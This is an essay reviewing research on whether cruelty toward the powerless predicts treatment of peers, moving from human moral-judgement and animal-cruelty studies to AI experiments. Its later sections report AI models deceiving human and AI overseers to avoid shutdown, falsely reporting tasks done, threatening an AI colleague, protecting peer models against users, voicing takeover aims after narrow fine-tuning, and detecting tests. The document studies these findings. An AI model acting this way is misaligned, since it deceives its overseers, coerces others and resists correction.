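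In a study of whether people judge a person separately from the act, 68 undergraduates read about two men who each learn that a girlfriend has been unfaithful. One man beats her up, and the other beats up her cat. The students compared the men on scales from 1 to 7, where 4 meant no difference and higher numbers meant the man who beat the cat was worse. They thought beating the girlfriend was the more immoral act, with an average rating of 3.04. But they thought the man who beat the cat was the worse person, with an average of 4.47 across eight questions about character, such as which man was more sadistic and which was more likely to help the homeless.

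In Tannenbaum and colleagues' *Supplementary materials*, 52 of the 68 students (76 percent) were harsher on the cat-beater when judging character than when judging actions. Fourteen showed the opposite pattern and two showed neither. Many of the 52 differed only in degree, for instance by rating the girlfriend-beater worse on both counts but by a smaller margin on character. Only 21 students clearly said that one man had done the worse thing and the other was the worse person. All 21 judged the girlfriend-beater's act worse and the cat-beater's character worse.

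The rarity of beating cats does not seem to explain why people think worse of the cat-beater. The students did think it was much the rarer act, but how much rarer they thought it was had almost no correlation with how badly they thought of the cat-beater (−0.05). The split between act and character also remained when the researchers controlled for rarity. However, most students agreed that beating cats was rarer, so their answers may have varied too little for a correlation to show up.

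Comparing the men side by side might also have encouraged the students to look for a contrast. So in the next study, 273 adults each read about only one of the men and judged either his action or his character on a 100-point scale. They first read about three other wrongdoers, including a con artist who took elderly people's savings, so that they wouldn't put every answer at the top of the scale. Beating the girlfriend scored 80 for wrongness and beating the cat scored 73, but the cat-beater scored 61 for bad character and the girlfriend-beater scored 51. These gaps were moderate, at 0.35 standard deviations (a unit based on how much individual answers vary) for the act and 0.50 for character, and participants thought badly of both men.

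A third study was closer to choosing a partner. Eighty-one adults considered two candidates for chief executive. One wanted $2 million a year, and the other wanted $1 million plus a signing bonus worth $40,000. Depending on the version, the bonus was cash, a marble table, or a marble table engraved with the candidate's portrait. On a scale from −3 to 3, participants favoured hiring the cheaper candidate by 0.83 when he asked for cash. They leaned against him by 0.54 when he asked for the plain table and by 1.04 when he asked for the engraved one, even though the other candidate would cost the company almost a million dollars more. Differences in how revealing participants found the request accounted for about a fifth of the effect. The money belonged to a hypothetical company, however, and participants might have been more forgiving if it had been their own.

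### Judging the person instead of the act

Uhlmann, Pizarro and Diermeier build a general account on findings like these in *A Person-Centered Approach to Moral Judgment*. They argue that people often judge whether somebody is good or bad and treat the act as evidence, whereas most theories of moral judgement assume that people judge whether the act was right or wrong. People care about character because it helps them predict who will cooperate and who will cheat. A small harm can therefore matter more to them than a large one if it reveals more about someone's character.

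Uhlmann and colleagues collect findings on which acts people think reveal character. Bad acts usually count for more than good ones, because someone who gives to charity may only be trying to impress. People also read more into an act if it was rare or extreme, required a sacrifice, or was decided on quickly, and less into one that could have had several motives. Observers think worse of a killer who shows signs of enjoyment, though they don't judge the killing itself to be any more wrong.

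In one experiment, participants read about a manager who mistreated only his Black employees or one who mistreated all his employees. The bigoted manager harmed far fewer people, but participants found his behaviour more informative about his character. This is a little surprising if people judge character to protect themselves, since an employee who isn't Black would have more to fear from the manager who mistreats everyone. An AI agent that mistreats only some groups resembles the bigoted manager. Human observers apparently hold selective mistreatment against people even when a purely self-interested observer might find it reassuring.

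### Does cruelty to animals predict violence toward people?

Both groups of researchers suggest that participants may have been right about the cat-beater, because cruelty to animals predicts other antisocial behaviour. But participants thought he was a worse person than a man who had beaten up a woman. Research on animal cruelty mostly compares people who have been cruel to animals with people who haven't, so it doesn't show that someone who beats a cat is more dangerous than someone known to beat people. Anyone worried about being attacked should presumably worry more about the person who beats people.

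There is better support for the more modest claim that people who are cruel to animals are more likely than others to hurt people. Longobardi and Badenes-Ribera, in *The relationship between animal cruelty in children and adolescent and interpersonal violence*, reviewed 32 studies published between 1995 and 2017. They concluded that repeated cruelty to animals in childhood and adolescence predicts violence toward people in adulthood.

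Eighteen of the 32 samples in this evidence came from prisons. Six of the papers used the same 180 inmates, and another four shared a group of 261, so there are fewer independent results than papers. Most of the studies also relied on people's memories, sometimes of events decades earlier. Prison samples are also likely to miss people who were cruel to animals as children but never hurt anybody afterwards. Longobardi and Badenes-Ribera cite the sociologist Clifton Flynn's point that most children who abuse animals don't go on to be violent toward people.

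*Was Jack the Ripper a Slaughterman?* describes an earlier, more skeptical review from 1987. Most of the 15 studies it covered found no link, and the reviewers called the supporting data "soft and of dubious reliability". However, the five studies that found a link had looked for repeated violence. Nearly all the others had counted single acts, which may have hidden a real pattern.

To know how much to infer from cruelty, an observer also needs to know how common it is among people who aren't violent. Patterson-Kane and Piper (2009), in *Animal Abuse as a Sentinel for Human Violence*, found that violent offenders were likelier than others to report having abused animals, but that most of them reported no abuse at all. Patterson-Kane (2017), in *The Link*, adds that about 30 percent of ordinary men commonly admit to at least one such act. The figures vary enormously with who is asked and what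 counts:

| Comparison | Cruelty in the violent group | Cruelty in the comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Women who had been abused, and women who hadn't, reporting cruelty to pets | 53% | 13% |
| Men arrested for domestic violence, and the general population | 41% | 1.5% |
| Violent men and ordinary men, pooled from many studies | 36% | 36% |

The top two rows come from *Animal Cruelty and Neighborhood Conditions*. The bottom row comes from a table on an unsigned blog, *Incidence of Reported Prior Animal Abuse in Groups of Males Only* (2010). It is weaker evidence against the link than it looks, because most of the "ordinary men" in it are schoolchildren from two surveys. Without them, the rate in that group falls to 21 percent.

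Even a strong link can leave an observer wrong most of the time. Suppose that 100 women out of 1,000 have a violent partner. At the rates in the top row, 53 of those 100 would report cruelty to pets, and so would 117 of the other 900. Someone who learns that a woman has reported such cruelty should therefore raise their estimate of the chance that her partner is violent from 10 percent to 31 percent. That is a good reason to look more closely, but an observer who assumed that the partner was violent would be wrong more than two times out of three.

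Severe cruelty is probably better evidence. Patterson-Kane notes that repeated, deliberate, hands-on violence, especially toward family pets, is rare in the general population and more strongly linked to violence against people. *Violence in Animal Cruelty Offenders* examines 259 cases of active cruelty by male offenders, 60 percent of whom had also been arrested for violence against people at some point. All of them had been arrested for their cruelty, however, so the figure can't be applied to everyone who has mistreated an animal.

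Two recent surveys sampled students and adolescents rather than prisoners. *Intentional Harm to Animals* (Bègue, Garcet and Weinberger, 2025) surveyed 55,040 students in France, of whom 6.4 percent said they had abused an animal. Those students tended to be more callous, more impulsive and keener on thrills. Their callousness fits participants' judgement that the cat-beater lacked feeling. *Juveniles and animal abuse in Finland* (Vähä-Aho and Kaakinen, 2025) surveyed a representative sample of 5,674 adolescents and found that 5 percent had abused an animal. Those who had were more likely to bully others and to commit non-violent offences, but the study found no association with violent offending.

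These findings support Kant's claim about evidence better than his claim about causes. Longobardi and Badenes-Ribera found studies in which cruelty to animals usually came before other offences, as it would if cruelty hardened people. But a violent home could produce the same order. In the French survey, students who had seen their father attack their mother were particularly likely to have abused animals. Cruelty also seems to predict theft and other non-violent crime about as well as it predicts violence, which would be odd if cruelty led to crime mainly by dulling people's sensitivity to suffering. Some researchers think fearlessness and poor self-restraint explain both the cruelty and the crime.

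This research is also hard to apply to peers, because many of the human victims were weak too. Abused partners and bullied classmates usually can't do much to the person hurting them. Someone who is cruel to animals may be the human version of a selective agent, and studies of bullying and domestic violence would hardly detect the selectivity.

### Trusted more, but no more trustworthy

An observer choosing a business partner wants to know whether the partner will keep the money, and violence is a rough guide to that. In *People making deontological judgments in the Trapdoor dilemma are perceived to be more prosocial ...*, Capraro, Sippel and colleagues (2018) used the trust game to test whether people keep the money.

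The participants read about a runaway trolley that is about to kill five workers. A man called Adam could save them by opening a trapdoor under a very large stranger. The stranger would die, but their body would stop the trolley. The stranger is the powerless party here. People who say Adam shouldn't open the trapdoor are giving a deontological answer, one that follows a rule, in this case a rule against using a person merely as a means.

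Seventy-two participants said what Adam should do and then played the receiver. Another 168 played the sender, knowing how their receiver had answered. Each sender could keep 20 cents or pass it to the receiver, who got triple the amount and could return some of it. Senders trusted the rule-followers more, but the rule-followers returned 33.2 percent of the money and the others returned 34.4 percent, a difference small enough to be chance. In both cases, senders who passed on the money got back about the 20 cents they had given up, so they gained nothing by trusting the rule-followers more.

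The same thing happened in a second experiment with 841 people, in which one player decided how much of 20 cents to give to another player who had no say. Participants expected rule-followers to give 30 percent and the others 24 percent, but rule-followers gave 22 percent and the others gave 24. The recipient here was also powerless, so even a stated concern for one powerless person did not predict generosity to another.

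Observers may judge people fairly well by what they do for the weak and less well by what they say about them. People who told a researcher what Adam should do didn't have to give anything up for the stranger. In the experiment by Jordan and colleagues, actors who had really given money to a powerless player did return more to their partners. Capraro and colleagues also mention a study in which rule-followers were no more trustworthy in a hypothetical trust game but did contribute more in a hypothetical group project. An AI peer would have even less reason to be impressed by another agent's stated concern for humans, since any language model can produce such statements.

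### When everyone does it

People who eat meat generally trust one another, even though most of them know something about how farms treat animals. Slaveholders traded with one another and lent one another money, though each knew how the others treated people who had almost no power to resist. If treatment of the weak revealed character in any simple way, we would expect people in both groups to be afraid of one another.

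They weren't necessarily making a mistake. If honest and dishonest merchants in a town are equally likely to own slaves, a buyer who finds out that a merchant owns slaves has learned nothing about whether he pays his debts, however terrible slavery is. When mistreating a group is normal, people can take part just by doing what their neighbours do, without being unusually callous or reckless, and trustworthy people are about as likely to do that as anyone else. This is probably the most serious objection to extending the waiter rule to AIs.

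Research on animal cruelty can't answer this question, because most of the studies leave out harm that society accepts. The usual definition of animal cruelty begins with "socially unacceptable behavior", and Longobardi and Badenes-Ribera point out that it excludes legal hunting and some farming practices. Researchers have therefore mostly studied people who broke the norms of their own society.

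Hunting partly tests whether accepted killing reveals how a person treats people. In a 2002 study by Flynn, reported on the blog with the pooled table, hunters in his sample were more likely than others to have harmed wild animals and damaged property, but not to have abused other animals or been violent toward people. This is consistent with accepted killing revealing little about how a person treats people. It also counts somewhat against the idea that killing animals hardens people, although Kant, who allowed painless slaughter, might have said that hunting needn't be cruel. This is only one study, and nobody seems to have done an equivalent one on slaveholders' debts.

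How someone treats the weak is informative mostly when it departs from the norm. Uhlmann and colleagues make a similar point about the bigoted manager, whose conduct they think is revealing because Americans have strong norms against treating people badly for their ethnicity. If every manager in a town did the same, such conduct would reveal much less, though observers could still learn something from a manager who was harsher than the others.

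The cat study doesn't fit this conclusion perfectly. Both men broke a norm, and the students thought the man who beat his girlfriend had done the worse thing, but they didn't think he was the worse person. He should have seemed worse if more serious violations revealed more about character. Rarity doesn't seem to explain the result either, because the students' views of how rare each act was didn't predict their views of character. Breaking a norm may draw observers' attention, while something else determines how much they infer.

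One possible explanation is that the man had no ordinary motive for attacking the cat, which hadn't done anything to him. Jealousy explains why a man might attack an unfaithful girlfriend, although it doesn't excuse him. But the cat was also much weaker than he was, and the experiment can't separate the effect of its innocence from that of its weakness. A further experiment could ask participants about a man who attacked his girlfriend's brother, who is just as innocent but can hit back. If they thought just as badly of him, powerlessness would have little to do with it. Tannenbaum and colleagues say they didn't set out to explain why animal cruelty is so revealing.

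Observers react to breaches of their own norms, but a breach is reliable evidence of an actor's character only if the actor lives by the same norms. A visitor from a country where people eat dogs may horrify his hosts and still be as honest as they are. People who hear that an AI agent has cheated an old man will judge it by human norms, while another AI will judge it by whatever is normal among AIs. If cheating humans were normal among AIs, an agent that refused would stand out. Its peers might find it unsettling, as a slaveholder would have found an abolitionist, or they might take its refusal as a sign of unusual integrity.

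## Whether an AI's conduct toward humans predicts its conduct toward other AIs

Suppose an AI agent's peer learns that the agent has been overcharging an old man whose savings it manages. To conclude that the agent would make a bad partner, the peer must accept three premises: that the agent mistreated the man, that it did so out of a general disposition, such as a readiness to exploit anyone who relies on it, and that this disposition also governs how it treats other AIs.

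Any of these assumptions can be false. The agent's owner may have ordered the overcharging, in which case the peer has learned more about the owner than about the agent. Or the agent may be willing to exploit anyone but behave well toward peers because they can retaliate.

Most of the dispute is about whether an AI that mistreats humans would also mistreat other AIs. A selective agent mistreats only the powerless, so a peer that avoided it for overcharging an old man would be giving up a good partner.

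In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a security test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Perrault and Wilder's *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026), some of the agents appeared to sacrifice their own chances of success to help the group. The agents thus wronged a company while seeming loyal to one another. But they may have been little more than copies of one another, and Perrault and Wilder argue that nobody can tell from the public evidence whether they cared about each other or simply shared a goal. The incident also doesn't show how such agents would treat an unfamiliar AI. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* describes a similar pattern, in which models worked against their users' goals to protect another model.

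### The farmer, the car dealer and the colonists

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit whose leaders expect superhuman AI to kill everyone unless people stop building it. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, from the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, MIRI says that an AI that stole from humans probably wouldn't look like a thief to other AIs. If you saw a farmer take eggs from a hen in his barn, you wouldn't think he was a thief. Two AIs could likewise agree to respect each other's property without agreeing that humans own most of the Earth, and each could keep that agreement while taking whatever humans have.

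When a farmer takes his hens' eggs, his neighbours learn nothing about how he treats people, partly because taking eggs is normal, and normal mistreatment reveals little about character. They also know that he draws the line between hens and people, because they draw it there too, and none of them can end up on the hens' side of it.

MIRI's other example, in *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, is a used-car dealer who is honest with mechanics, because they can tell whether a car works, but dishonest with anyone who looks gullible. Humans are like the gullible customers because they can't look at a young AI and work out how it will behave once it is far more intelligent. Other AIs might be like the mechanics, especially if they can inspect one another's minds.

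But a mechanic who hears that the dealer sells broken cars to pensioners has learned something useful. The dealer is honest only where the customer can check. The mechanic can still buy cars from him, but unlike the farmer's neighbours, he has to keep checking, and he probably shouldn't buy something he lacks the expertise to inspect, such as a boat.

The same page mentions European colonists who made treaties with Native American tribes and broke them once the tribes could no longer resist. MIRI uses this to argue that humans often fail to keep their word to those much weaker than themselves, so we shouldn't expect better from AIs. The example is also a warning to any AI that might fall behind in power, because the tribes were once strong enough for the colonists to want treaties with them.

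### What an uncertain observer still learns

The best reply to the farmer argument is that an observer may not know where an actor draws the line, or which side the observer will be on. The farmer draws it between humans and hens, the dealer between people who can check and people who can't, and the colonists between the strong and the weak. An AI that mistreats humans could be drawing any of these lines, because humans are a different kind of thing from an AI, can't check its work and, in the imagined future, are weak. An AI observing this knows that humans are on the wrong side of the line, but doesn't know why.

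Suppose half of the agents that mistreat humans do so because their victims are human, and the other half would mistreat anyone weak enough. The observer thinks there is a 20 percent chance that it will become the weaker party before the partnership ends, so its chance of suffering the same treatment is 10 percent. If it would gain 5 from a partnership without betrayal and lose 5 from a betrayal, it can expect to gain 4 on average and should go ahead. If it would lose 100 from a betrayal, because the agent would take everything it owned, it can expect to lose 5.5 on average and should stay away. The reply is therefore strong for deep, lasting partnerships, but weak for small purchases or for an observer that is confident of staying strong.

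The reply is also stronger if AIs treat some AIs better than others, and present models do. Perrault and Wilder tested three on a simulated platform where each copy of a model had to earn credits to pay for its own upkeep, and the platform shut down any copy that ran out. The models chose between assignments that paid different amounts to themselves and to another AI. OpenAI's *GPT Sol 5.6* valued the other AI's credits as highly as its own if the prompt called that AI its "continuation" or "fork", or gave it similar goals. It valued other AIs' credits less. *GLM 5.3* behaved similarly. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* was generous to nearly every AI, but it was more willing to let one shut down if that AI spent its spare credits on video games.

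A difference in name alone could also change how a model treated another AI. Sol often accepted its own shutdown so that a continuation could receive 10,000 credits, but it almost never did so for a fork, even though the prompts described the two in identical terms apart from the name. Another AI would have trouble finding out which distinctions a model made. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) finds that when models are told how similar another AI is to them, the effect on cooperation varies drastically from one model to the next.

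Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, split 64 agents into two arbitrary groups and had them divide points between pairs of recipients. When one recipient came from each group, the agents favoured their own group. The favouritism disappeared when the researchers told the agents that the other group consisted entirely of humans. These agents were fairer to humans than to unfamiliar AIs, the reverse of what MIRI's farmer would lead us to expect.

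### How many selective agents the signal can survive

The signalling example can be extended to include selective agents. In that example, 40 percent of agents were trustworthy toward peers, and treating humans well took little sacrifice from 80 percent of them and from 20 percent of the exploitative agents. Let *f* be the share of the peer-trustworthy agents to whom the 80 percent rate applies. The rest are selective, and since they have no scruples about humans, the 20 percent rate applies to them as it does to exploiters. Kindness to humans is then cheap for a share *s* of all peer-trustworthy agents, where

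*s* = 0.8*f* + 0.2(1 − *f*) = 0.2 + 0.6*f*.

The share *t* of exploitative agents for whom it is cheap is still 0.2. An observer should accept agents that treat humans well only if *s*/*t* is greater than *c*/*b*, which was 1.5 in the example. Therefore

(0.2 + 0.6*f*) / 0.2 = 1 + 3*f* > 1.5,

which means that *f* must be greater than one sixth.

| Peer-trustworthy agents that aren't selective | Estimate after kindness to humans | Estimate after mistreatment | Observer's average gain per agent met, if it accepts only kind ones |
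|---|---|---|---|
| All | 73% | 14% | 1.0 |
| Half | 63% | 29% | 0.4 |
| One sixth | 50% | 37% | 0 |
| None | 40% | 40% | −0.2 |

The signal can hold with more selective AIs than the farmer argument suggests, even if they are four out of five of the AIs that deal fairly with peers. On these numbers, it fails only if their share is at least five sixths, so MIRI would have to show more than that selective AIs are possible or even common.

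But the signal becomes much less useful well before that point. If half of the trustworthy agents are selective, an observer that accepts only agents that are kind to humans rejects 68 out of 100, including 20 that would have been good partners. If it had any other evidence about those 20, such as their records with peers, it would want to use that instead.

The threshold also depends on the stakes. If the observer loses 10 instead of 5 by accepting an exploitative partner, *c*/*b* rises to 3 and *f* must be greater than two thirds. If the stakes are the original ones but 60 percent of agents are trustworthy, the observer would accept a stranger by default, and mistreatment would change its decision only if *f* is greater than four ninths. The threshold of one sixth therefore holds only under one set of assumptions, and nobody knows the real value of *f* for future AIs.

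### Does bad conduct spread?

Experiments on present models can at least test whether bad conduct toward humans tends to come from something general. Fine-tuning trains a model further on a fairly small set of examples. Developers can use it to train a model to wrong people in one narrow way, then check whether the model also behaves worse in other ways.

Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that training a model on a narrow task can make it misbehave on unrelated ones, an effect researchers call *emergent misalignment*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write computer code with security holes. According to *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026), the model then asserted on unrelated topics that AI should enslave humans, and its rate of misaligned behaviour on unrelated tasks rose from zero to about 20 percent. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) adds that the model said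 it was willing to kill people and wanted to take over the world.

The training resembles cheating the old man. A user asks for help, the model provides insecure code without saying so, and the user may not know enough to notice. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) note in *An Emergent Mirage* that matched training without the insecure code didn't have the same effect, so the harm in the examples seems to matter.

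A popular explanation is that a language model learns from human writing what malicious characters are like, and training on bad examples pushes it into playing one. Some evidence supports this. Researchers can find patterns in a model's internal activity that correspond to such a persona. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a test in which suppressing the pattern throughout training cut broad misalignment from 4.75 percent to 1.6 percent, while suppressing a random pattern left it at 4.4 percent. The model still learned the narrow coding skill. We would expect these results if the insecure code and the other bad behaviour had a common source. But under a different training method, steering the model away from the persona raised misalignment from about 24 percent to about 51 percent, which is hard to reconcile with a simple version of this explanation.

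Misalignment from narrow training also spreads unevenly. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning *Llama-3.3-70B* on risky financial advice raised the rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7 percent but lowered the model's score on a separate honesty test only from 56.3 to 46.2 percent. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also describes the effect as broad but uneven across questions. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) trained versions of one model on six kinds of bad example. Some of the resulting models that behaved harmfully described themselves as misaligned, but others identified as aligned AI systems, so a peer couldn't tell the two kinds apart by asking.

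Rao and colleagues tried to reverse the effect by training a model on bad financial advice, then good advice, then bad again. About 40 good examples seemed to work, and the model then resisted the second round of bad advice. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. With the lengths matched, the quick recovery largely disappeared and the model became misaligned again. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) argues that researchers should study how training data generalise instead of explaining emergent misalignment by comparing models to people. That criticism is also fair here, because the waiter rule is an inference about people.

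Some narrow dishonesty hardly spreads. In *Models Don't Seem to Be Dishonest in the Way Humans Are*, Africa and Pfau (2026) had Qwen 2.5 32B guess the gender of bloggers from their posts, then fine-tuned some copies on the model's own plausible but wrong arguments and others on its correct ones. Both kinds of training had the same effect on a test of honesty about Chinese censorship. They then trained the model on persuasive wrong answers it had given while its internal activity mostly pointed to the right one, so that it was in some sense contradicting what it knew. This dishonesty spread slightly, but it didn't make the model more likely to lie under pressure in another test. Africa and Pfau suspect that a model has to register its conduct as sneaky before the conduct generalises, although telling their model that it was playing a deceiver had no consistent effect either.

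One kind of bad conduct toward humans is sometimes evidence of a general problem, and it is probably better evidence if it required deceiving or endangering someone. But tests for emergent misalignment mostly measure how a model answers a person's questions. Rao and colleagues, for example, used eight harmless questions, with 50 answers to each. Such answers don't show whether a model that tells a human that AI should rule the world would also cheat another AI in a trade.

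*Social Priors* comes closer to testing whether conduct toward humans carries over to other AIs. The researchers fine-tuned *Qwen3-32B* on invented articles and reports in which most chatbot users are trying to exploit somebody. The model became suspicious of people and attributed bad intentions to 78 percent of harmless requests. Shown a record in which the other player had returned very little, it sent $0.08 of its $10 to a person but $7.19 to a random device with the same record. The researchers also placed a copy of this model in a simulated fishery with four ordinary agents. The group could keep fishing for a year if each agent took 10 tons in the first month and limited its catch afterwards. The suspicious agent took an average of 23.3 tons in the first month. It privately planned to mislead the others in every run, and none of the 15 groups lasted the year. When the agent had instead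 been trained on stories of helpful users, 14 of 15 groups lasted.

A model that had learned to think badly of humans also cheated its fellow agents in a fishery. This is some of the best evidence that an AI's conduct toward humans predicts its conduct toward other AIs. However, the researchers taught the model to distrust people, which is different from mistreating them. At least one agent also had a human name, Luke, so the model may have thought of the other fishers as people.

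### Lying to a human and lying to an AI

A more direct approach is to put the same model in the same situation with a human and then with an AI. In one small 2026 experiment, GPT-5 played Alex, an AI team leader at an analytics firm. Alex had wrongly cleared a warning that could have prevented a failure, and only Alex knew. An overseer was reviewing what went wrong, and Alex could either lie or admit the mistake and risk being shut down or demoted.

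GPT-5 deceived a human overseer about 56 percent of the time and an AI overseer 94 percent of the time. The prompt made clear that the overseer would act on the report without auditing it, so the difference shouldn't come from a belief that humans are better at catching lies. When it deceived a human, GPT-5 left out the warning or implied that everything had happened automatically. In about half the cases where it deceived an AI, it went further, for example by inventing a review.

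The experimenter then kept the AI overseer and added a senior director who took no part in the review. *GPT-5* deceived in 45 of 50 runs when the director was an AI and in 29 when the director was human. Its behavior seems to have depended on whom the process was ultimately for. A second scenario, in which Alex could exaggerate its team's performance, produced a similar gap.

These results cover only one model and two closely related scenarios. Claude 4.0 lied to everyone 95 to 100 percent of the time, so no difference could show up. But the results suggest that some models treat humans better than they treat other AIs. An AI that watched GPT-5 deal with a human would then expect better treatment from GPT-5 than it would get.

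### Managers who threaten

*Coercion and deception in AI-to-AI management* (2026), by the research group Compassion in Machine Learning, describes a test of how six AI models treat another AI that refuses a request. In an imaginary office, each model needed a simple piece of work, such as tidying a data file, from an AI colleague called Atlas, which politely refused every time. The model could message Atlas again, report to a human that the work had failed, or falsely report that it was done. The researchers rated the pressure on Atlas on a nine-level scale, from rewording the request to threatening Atlas's existence. They did not instruct the models to apply pressure.

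In the basic version, where the model was a coordinator with no authority over Atlas, the four models from other developers threatened Atlas's existence in 89 of 120 conversations. Anthropic's two models did so in one of 60. Making the model Atlas's manager made things worse. When the researchers also hid the rating scale, the four models' threats rose from 109 in 240 conversations to 166.

| Developer | Model | Usual limit of pressure on Atlas | False reports of success when there was no honest way to report failure |
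|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | *Claude Sonnet 4.6* and *Claude Opus 4.8* | Rewording the request | None |
| OpenAI | *GPT-5.2* | Threats | None |
| DeepSeek | *DeepSeek V4 Pro* | Threats | None |
| xAI | *Grok 4.3* | Threats | At least 20 of 30 |
| Google | *Gemini 2.5 Pro* | Threats | At least 20 of 30 |

The study didn't include a human subordinate, so it can't show whether these models would have threatened a person. Atlas is also an odd stand-in for a peer. It was more like the waiter, because it could be shut down for not doing the work and couldn't retaliate.

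Still, the reports went to humans and the threats went to an AI, so the table gives a rough idea of whether lying to humans predicts threatening an AI. Four of the six models threatened Atlas, including both that lied to humans and two of the four that didn't. Honesty toward humans was therefore only weakly associated with better treatment of an AI, and six models from five developers are far too few to settle the question. The lying also depended heavily on the situation. Once *Grok* and *Gemini* had an honest way to report failure, *Grok* stopped lying and *Gemini* lied in one conversation out of 30, but the threats did not decrease.

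Despite Anthropic's good result here, its models may not always get along with other AIs. *When AI Agents Clash*, a trade-press article, describes an experiment in which Anthropic gave three Claude agents incompatible instructions within one software project. It also reports the researchers' warning that such arrangements can quickly lead to sabotage.

Circumstances matter in trade between AIs as well. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) had AI agents run competing businesses and email one another. Of their 2,583 emails, 12.6 percent were misaligned, mostly because they contained false claims that the recipient could have checked. Agents were more likely to send misaligned emails when they were short of stock or had just received a misaligned email themselves. If an agent's honesty toward peers depends this much on how its business is going,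 its treatment of humans can predict that honesty only to a limited extent.

### Averages and predictions

A comparison like the one with *GPT-5* shows that the model lies more to AIs than to humans on average. An observer choosing between two agents needs to know whether the one that lies more to humans also lies more to AIs, which the comparison doesn't measure. If every model lied to AIs exactly 30 percentage points more often than to humans, a model's rate of lying to humans would still perfectly predict its rate of lying to AIs. To measure how well one predicts the other, researchers would need to test many independently trained models with both kinds of partner.

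The preference for humans could nevertheless spoil the signal if it is stronger in some models than in others. Suppose developers have trained a share *g* of the agents that exploit peers to be as kind to humans as trustworthy agents are, so that the 80 percent rate applies to them too. With 40 percent of agents trustworthy and the original stakes, the signal then works only if

*f* > 1/6 + 3*g*/2.

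If a third of exploitative agents have been trained to treat humans well, the threshold rises from one sixth to two thirds. If more than five ninths have, the signal fails even when no trustworthy agent is selective. Teaching every AI to treat humans well is good for humans, but it also means that other AIs learn less about an AI from seeing it do so.

### When the model knows it is a test

Most of this evidence comes from tests, and models can often tell tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models transcripts of both. For a random pair of one test and one real transcript, the models would rate the test as more test-like between 76 and 89 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50 percent. Within each of the three big American developers' model families, the newest model was the best at telling the two apart.

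A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual, or it may behave worse because it has concluded that nobody will get hurt. Either could distort a comparison of how it treats humans and how it treats AIs. Since most safety training and testing involves humans, a scene with a human in it may look more like a test of good conduct, and the model may then be kinder to the human than it would be in real use. A scene in which one AI bullies another might look more like a game. In the office study, DeepSeek referred to being tested in 10 of 30 conversations as a manager and in 4 of 30 as a coordinator. As a manager, it tended to threaten Atlas in the conversations where it had recognised the test.

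The experimenter who studied *GPT-5*'s lies also tried newer models, including *GPT-5.5*, but gave up because the models kept detecting that the situation was artificial. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator has declined to issue an alignment assessment of a model for a similar reason.

Researchers disagree about how much a model's written thoughts about being tested affect its behavior, and *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews the evidence. Schoen and colleagues found that adding or removing these thoughts changed how often a model acted covertly, whereas Knecht and colleagues found at most small effects on the answers of open models. Written thoughts are also an unreliable guide to what a model has noticed, since it may recognize a test without mentioning it. In one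 version of their experiment, Perrault and Wilder told the models outright that they were in an evaluation. GLM mentioned a test or simulation in 46 percent of its responses to that version and Fable in 29 percent, but Sol did so in only 4 of 400 responses across all versions.

### Why later models may be different

Even perfect tests of today's models would be limited evidence about AIs that no longer answer to anyone. Developers train their models on much of the same human writing and then train nearly all of them to be helpful and honest with people, so six models are not six independent cases. If Claude models treat both humans and AIs well, that may be because Anthropic trained them to do both, in which case their conduct wouldn't show that the two go together in minds generally.

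Human writing could be creating some of the connection between how a model treats humans and how it treats other AIs. In novels, a man who is cruel to his servants is often treacherous toward his friends too. If emergent misalignment happens because a model adopts a familiar bad character, the model may pick up the treachery along with the cruelty. Language models could therefore fit the waiter rule better than people do. An AI that learned mainly by practising tasks, or from text that other AIs wrote, might have no such character to adopt.

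Models' current dispositions are also easy to change. Perrault and Wilder found that rewording the task or suggesting a different role could dramatically change how their models behaved, and they warn against using the results to predict behaviour in new settings. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) finds that models from different developers and generations have become alike in how well they compete but differ in how they cooperate.

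Perrault and Wilder expect later models to have firmer dispositions, because an agent that works on its own among strangers isn't much use if its conduct depends on how somebody phrases a request. An agent's record would then be better evidence of its dispositions. But the pressure to become dependable would come from whoever pays for the agent's work or trades with it. Humans would benefit as long as they are the customers, but if the customers were mostly other AIs, the same pressure could produce agents that were dependable only toward AIs.

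## Why reputation tends to leave out those who cannot repay or retaliate

Other AIs could hold an agent's mistreatment of humans against it even if they learned nothing about its character from that mistreatment. They would only need a shared practice of lowering the reputation of agents that mistreat humans and withholding help from agents with bad reputations. Biologists and economists have worked out fairly precisely when such practices last. But their standard models assume that everyone who receives help can also give it, which isn't true of, for example, an old man whose savings an agent manages.

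### From image scores to standing

In the donation game, a donor gives up *c* so that a recipient gains *b*. The two might never meet again, so the donor can't rely on being repaid by the recipient. Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring*, showed that helping can still survive if donors favour recipients who have helped others. For this to work, the chance that a donor knows the recipient's record has to be greater than *c*/*b*. If *b* is 3 and *c* is 1, donors need to know the records of more than a third of the recipients they meet.

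*Effect of memory, intolerance and second-order reputation on cooperation* (2020) describes a scoring system in which a player gains a point for each act of help and loses one for each refusal. Suppose agent A fails to help B by accident and loses a point. C sees A's low score and refuses to help it. Such refusals are meant to discourage players from refusing help, but C loses a point too, and D then refuses to help C. *The evolution of conditional moral assessment in indirect reciprocity* (2016) calls a bad image "contagious" for this reason. C also had little reason to punish A, since helping A would have better protected C's own score.

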